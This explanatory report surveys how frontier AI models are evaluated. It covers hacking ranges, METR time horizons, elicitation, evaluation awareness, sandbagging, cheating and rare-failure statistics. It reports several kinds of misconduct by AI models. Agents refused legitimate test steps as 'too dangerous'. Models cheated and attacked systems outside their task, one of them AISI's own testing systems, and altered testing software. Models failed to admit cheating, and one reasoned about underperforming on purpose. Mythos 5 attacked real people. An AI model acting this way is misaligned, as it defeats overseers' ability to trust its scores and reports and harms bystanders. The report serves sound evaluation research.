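AISI built a cyber range called Zero Energy to answer that. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered sections, for corporate work, management and research. The article also lists a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated software meant to stop attacks on individual machines. The model had to gain administrative control of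 the research section with no login details and no instructions beyond the objective, and AISI had not planted a route for it to find.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished (an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

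The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. During the runs, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

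The model succeeded in all 12 runs against Zero Energy's network, so its true success rate there is probably at least 74 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. More runs on that network would narrow the interval, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about the model's success rate on other companies' networks.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer machines. Other conditions probably made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no human steering them. Unlike most networks, this one had no real users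 and none of the forgotten old equipment that attackers often exploit.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. AISI also described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That description fits what the models can do once inside a network, but not their ability to break in from outside, because a configuration mistake let them skip that step. AISI plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

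In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh similarly cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and its lack of defenders doesn't make the result less relevant to companies that also have none.

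GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it couldn't solve this range with the tools and budget AISI gave it. It might still succeed on a weaker network, or with a skilled person helping.

### Autonomy and AI research

Tests for loss of control check whether a model has the abilities that such a disaster would require, because there is no concrete target for the model to reach, such as the protected database in a hacking test. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has concentrated on two scenarios. In one, AI automates AI research, and capabilities advance faster than people can manage. In the other, called rogue replication, a model runs and maintains copies of itself outside anyone's control. Both would require a model to do long stretches of technical work without help, so METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

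METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it can't necessarily work unattended for two hours.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k) to the results. Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls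 as tasks get longer.

The chance of success can fall gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a k of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task from the 50 percent horizon lowers the chance of success only to about 40 percent, but the model still fails about one in five half-hour tasks. A horizon at 50 percent success or lower is more useful for assessing the risk of a single successful attack, while one at 80 percent or higher is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model for research.

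METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

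A test result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A foreign authority that accepted this conclusion would therefore be relying on the developer's figures as well as METR's.

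#### Long tasks and real work

A long time horizon shows that a model can do long, well-specified technical tasks that can be checked automatically, but most work is messier. METR's human testers were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might finish a two-hour task much faster. A short horizon is decent evidence against both of METR's threat models, as long as the evaluators gave the model suitable tools and enough computing time.

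The companies' internal records give shorter times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time (their 50 percent horizon) would therefore be somewhere near two to four hours on OpenAI's own work.

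In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the stricter standard of 80 percent success and finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Naam argues that charts like METR's badly mislead people about current abilities. That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a week-long horizon as a week of a researcher's job, but a weaker criticism of the test itself, because METR warns against that reading and researchers may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve. Still, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from the group's work, and none met its standard for employees.

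Evaluators studying the automation of AI research can also try to measure how much AI progress has accelerated. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Using the company's index of test scores, it estimated that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up, though METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it.

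A trial can isolate a model's effect better than company records can. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had a model, so this is the gain from a newer model over an older one. The gain over working without AI could be much larger.

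### Why tests wear out

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, to set lower and upper bounds on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

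METR enlarged the task set in January 2026 but acknowledged at the time that even the larger set had few tasks the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

A test is saturated when a model solves every task. The result still shows that the model can do at least that much, but a developer or government can no longer use the test to argue that a model falls short of a dangerous level. Saturation also makes agreement between countries less informative. Two laboratories that both record 12 successes out of 12 may still differ greatly in skill, and a harder test might have revealed the difference.

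Models keep improving while testers build a harder test. Suppose models can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and that this length keeps doubling every 3.6 months. In five months, the time AISI spent on Zero Energy, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.6. If a new test also took five months to build and had to stay difficult for a year afterwards, its longest tasks would need to take a person about 26 times as long as the current limit, or six months of full-time work. Someone would then have to pay experts to do those tasks for the human baseline, which would take longer than building Zero Energy did. Testers could estimate the human times instead, but the whole scale would then depend on guesses.

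Tests without a maximum score avoid part of this problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to make further gains. It then calculated the budget below which each model was better value than people, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. A stronger model would get a higher figure. But the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and one contest covers only a small part of AI research.

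Testers can also use tasks that require judgement, which models are worse at. People have to mark these tasks, so they are slow and expensive to run. In one such task in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

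## Why a test can understate the danger

Even a test that is hard enough for the newest models can greatly understate what they can do. Poor instructions, too little computing time or a tool that doesn't work can make a capable model fail. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and someone with more skill or patience than the testers may get it to do more.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. A careless test can therefore make a new model look no more capable than a much weaker one tested carefully.

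### Faults in the set-up

A prompt that works well for one company's model may work poorly for another's. If every model gets the same prompt, the scores partly measure how well that prompt happens to suit each model. *Best Practice*, guidance from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends that evaluators mark every model's answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts when they want to measure each model's best performance.

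Testers may also allow too few attempts. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one, but it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker may need only one success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. Resubmission improved results on all the benchmarks where they studied it. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and this feedback helped most on a set of software problems and an exam of expert knowledge. Whether a test should include such feedback depends on the threat model. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone planning to make a toxin may not find out until the laboratory work is done.

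Missing or broken tools can greatly lower scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from several testing organisations. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10 percent. Scoring bugs can also lower results, and one in a METR task set caused a 16 percent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Kirgis and colleagues also found that errors and ambiguities in an airline customer-service test set had led to an underestimate of nearly 50 percent in how often agents solved a task on all five attempts.

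Refusals are easy to mistake for inability, because an automatic scorer counts both as failures. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that they ran ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many ways.

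The best remedy is to test a version of the model without trained refusals, then read the transcripts for any refusals that remain. The transcripts can show that refusals lowered a score, but not what the score would have been without them. NAAIMES acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

The testers may also have a poor copy of the model. To save money, a hosting company may store its weights less precisely or limit how much text the model can consider at once. The company may also make a mistake in the software that formats the model's instructions. Two governments that test the same open-weight model through different hosts may therefore be testing materially different systems. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. This should catch a badly broken copy, but so few questions can't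 reliably reveal a drop in score from 80 percent to 60, for example.

### How much computing time the model gets

Testers usually stop a model when it has used a set number of tokens. Until late 2025, a larger budget seldom changed the result of a hacking test, because models lost track of their work or got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that AISI and the testing company Irregular had found recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the model a tool that helped it keep track of its earlier work. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

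The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S ≈ a + b log₂(T)

Here S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling of tokens. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points. If the line continued, reaching 55 percent would take 1.25 billion tokens.

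Attackers could easily afford the budgets that AISI tested. An attempt cost about $10 on average, and every attempt cost less than $60. Testing is expensive for evaluators because they run many tasks many times.

AISI later measured how the budget affects models' time horizons for 80 percent success on hacking tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports the results below and one for The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company.

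| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours with 50 million |
| Time horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours with 50 million |
| The Last Ones | No model finished with less than 30 million tokens | First completions with 30 million or more |

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a small budget makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated,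 with the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months.

Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. If so, it may help less with writing a plan for laboratory work than with hacking.

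McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score. The low end of the curve shows what someone with little money could do with the model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the model's limit is higher. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, although a time-out or poor handling of the model's memory can also flatten it. This method has exposed abilities that ordinary budgets missed, but it costs more as models improve. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones and to find the smallest budget that is still informative.

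### The elicitation procedure

AISI and NAAIMES recommend treating elicitation as an experiment. Their advice amounts to the following procedure:

1. Decide what the score is for. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do look for its best performance, while testers who want to know how a product works for customers copy the customers' conditions.
2. Measure a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt, and run a small pilot study.
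3. Divide the test items into three sets that don't overlap. The exploratory set has two to five items, the tuning set has roughly 70 to 80 percent of the total, and the final set has roughly 20 to 30 percent.
4. Try the exploratory items by hand. Read the answers and look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors, refusals and signs of a faulty copy.
5. Use the tuning set to improve the set-up. Testers can rewrite prompts, add tools such as a command line, let the model reason for longer, choose the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. They record every change, including the ones that didn't help.
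6. Fix the set-up and run it on the final set, with several trials per item. Report the score with its uncertainty and the settings that produced it.

Testers must not look at the final set while tuning, because they would probably choose a set-up that happened to suit those items. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 24 questions, and with every prompt the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. By luck alone, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 69 percent on average. On new questions, it would average 50 percent. NAAIMES calls this reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Reuse inflates the score, but it can also hide ability, because testers may stop looking for a better prompt once a lucky one scores well.

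Keeping the sets apart makes the final score less precise. A test with 100 items might use four for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. If the model gets 12 of those 24 right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 71 percent. This split is only a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that a test with very many items doesn't need to use most of them for tuning.

The procedure makes a score more trustworthy, but a technique that nobody has thought of yet could still raise the score. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

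### Single questions and long conversations

Tests of safeguards can also be too short. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper criticising safety tests that use a single prompt and count refusals. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user planning a romance scam asks a series of questions, supposedly to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A model could refuse an openly harmful request but provide the same information after several follow-up questions.

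A high refusal rate may also overstate a model's safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that rewards refusals, but a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Refusing every question about biology or cybersecurity would turn away people with legitimate questions. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

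Its main remedy is to have a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, which is a much stricter standard. If its mistakes were independent, a model that responds properly to 98 percent of messages would complete a 20-message conversation without a mistake only about two times in three.

Simulated conversations can expose failures that single prompts miss, but evaluators often need another AI model to mark the conversations. Anthropic warns that these judge models can miss harmful information, or give higher marks to long answers or to models from their own company. A judge may mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. People therefore have to check a sample of the marks.

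### When a model recognises a test

Even a long and realistic conversation may contain signs that it is a test. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, error messages revealed a file path that included the word "benchmark". According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers noticed this only later. A model may behave differently from how it would in real use if it recognises that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

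The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, but this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of unreleased models, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model may also mention that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so counting such mentions doesn't show how many results are wrong.

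A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it, as NAAIMES warns. Models don't write down everything that affects their answers, and some write very little before an action, so researchers also study their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used only this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. They scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, which might reflect an awareness of being tested or differences in the prompts' style or subject.

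Anthropic tries to determine whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores how strongly signs of test awareness are connected to a choice the model makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that scores reached the threshold for a connection in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the results for the effect.

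#### Which way the results are wrong

In a study published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases but only 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

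The researchers think the models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain the difference. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

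Other research suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which awareness that models expressed in words had a limited effect on their behaviour. In another, only five of 25 models differed by more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests when they believed the situation had changed. The research it surveys used only English, so the findings may not apply to tests in other languages. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

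A developer who dismisses bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model knew nobody was at risk may understate the danger, as AISI's experience with Mythos 5 suggests. In the July 2026 incident, the model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting isn't real.

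#### More realistic tests

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) can help identify which tests need this most. It uses transcripts from current evaluations and from real use to measure how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models can recognise each test.

OpenAI also builds tests from real conversations, with personal details removed, and asks different models to continue from the same point. When an agent needs to use a tool, another model simulates the tool's response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested. It also acknowledges that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, so tests need constant work to stay realistic.

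Comparing test results with behaviour in real use is probably the best check on whether that work has succeeded. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them, even though its estimate of how often they would ignore a warning was wrong. But developers can't use this check for a catastrophe that has never happened, and outside testers rarely have the records it requires.

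### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports two broad motives that Anthropic considers possible: reluctance to behave dishonestly, and a desire to improve the model's chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct the model to hold back. In each case, a capable model would get a low score, and more careful prompting might not raise it.

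In December 2025 AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so unprompted. Models do sometimes reason about underperforming, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer wrongly on purpose.

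Evaluators could look for sandbagging by giving a model two sets of equally difficult tasks and changing only the stated purpose. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the stated purpose would be the likely cause. Even the higher score would be only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the method would miss a model that held back equally whatever the stated purpose.

Researchers are also studying other ways to detect deliberate underperformance, and AISI published a comparison of ten methods in December 2025. Reading the model's reasoning sometimes helps, but this check would miss a model that didn't write its reasons down. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. It scored the same as a model that had never considered underperforming, so the risk was visible only in the transcript.

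### Models that cheat, and what transcripts reveal

Cheating causes the opposite error by raising a model's score above its real ability. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. AISI doesn't assume the model means to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat.

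The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. One model was working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It wrote and ran a program on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI thinks how a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

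Rates of cheating vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, which used 25 test scenarios. It found cheating 0.8 percent of the time in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If testers don't check for cheating when they compare these models, some scores may be inflated far more than others. How testers count cheating can also determine the result, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

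Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating, because it decides how much to write before each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

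A complete transcript records the model's actions as well as its reasoning, which makes shortcuts easier to find. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, copied a later version of the program they were supposed to repair, or changed the testing software to report success. The final score does not distinguish these shortcuts from honest solutions.

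An evaluation can produce far more transcripts than people can read. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a clear question and reading a sample by hand. A model may have used a shortcut if it succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or if it passed hard tasks but failed easy ones. If runs ended near a limit or after a tool error, the results may underestimate what the model can do. Once researchers know what to look for, they can have an AI model search the full set, then check a sample of its labels against people's judgements.

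AISI revised its automated monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that people had already found. It also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in those results, but it acknowledges that the monitor may miss some attempts. More capable models may also find shortcuts that are harder to recognise, and testers have less time to look for them when developers release models quickly.

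Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up answers but makes a hacking test less realistic. Training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental remedy. The low rates of cheating in some recent models suggest that developers can reduce it, at least in the scenarios that Gray Swan used.

Transcript review also depends on access. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because it didn't have full access to those models' reasoning. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's work and any AI judge's marking, and to record the model version, hosting provider, exact test code and all settings. With those records, another laboratory could look for refusals, broken tools and cheating in a test it didn't run.

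## Estimating how often a rare, severe failure will happen

Testers can avoid all of these mistakes and still learn little about very rare failures. A typical test has at most a few thousand trials, while people send popular models billions of messages a day. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur thousands of times a day, but a test of 3,000 messages would have about a 0.3 percent chance of catching it.

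### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

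After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. A model that failed that often would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the testers couldn't tell. To get the bound down to one in a million, they would need about three million clean trials. If they saw a single failure, they would need about 4.7 million trials for the same bound. In AISI's study of token budgets for hacking tests, an attempt cost $10 on average. At that price, three million trials would cost $30 million for one model.

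### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and many trials in an AI test aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 questions asked 100 times each. If the model's failures depend mostly on the question, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 percent.

Asking many questions once each has the opposite weakness, because a model's answers vary and a dangerous one may appear only after thousands of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around their refusals. It compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same question.

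| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers. At this scale, if the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63 percent of the questions look dangerous. To measure a rare failure, testers need a judge whose false alarms are even rarer, or people to check every case it flags.

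Test inputs may also differ from real ones, and small differences can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each question 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording.

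A developer can reduce this problem by replaying real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does to make its tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the share of bad answers in such replays to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the categories where both methods applied.

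Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a shortcut the model had picked up in training. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of the largest errors on differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that responded differently, and think engineers can fix many of them.

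The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Outside testers rarely have a developer's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on a public collection of chats. The predictions were weaker but still useful, so a government could make a rough version of the forecast.

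The calculation is even less valid for attacks, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million defeats a safeguard, ordinary users will rarely send it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it. An attacker can also repeat a prompt that rarely works until it succeeds. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on how hard people try, and it changes whenever the developer repairs a safeguard. For deliberate misuse, measuring how long skilled attackers take to defeat the safeguards is probably more informative.

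### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and two academic institutions, starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both produce a refusal even if this probability is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher ones.

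Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from shorter records, suggests how the worst cases grow. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

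They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should then score about −(log n + b)/a, and they convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. Without having seen a single failure, the testers would forecast a probability of about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000, which is a serious weakness.

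Jones and colleagues tested this method on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that wasn't trained to refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For most of the experiments, the researchers used the tested model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

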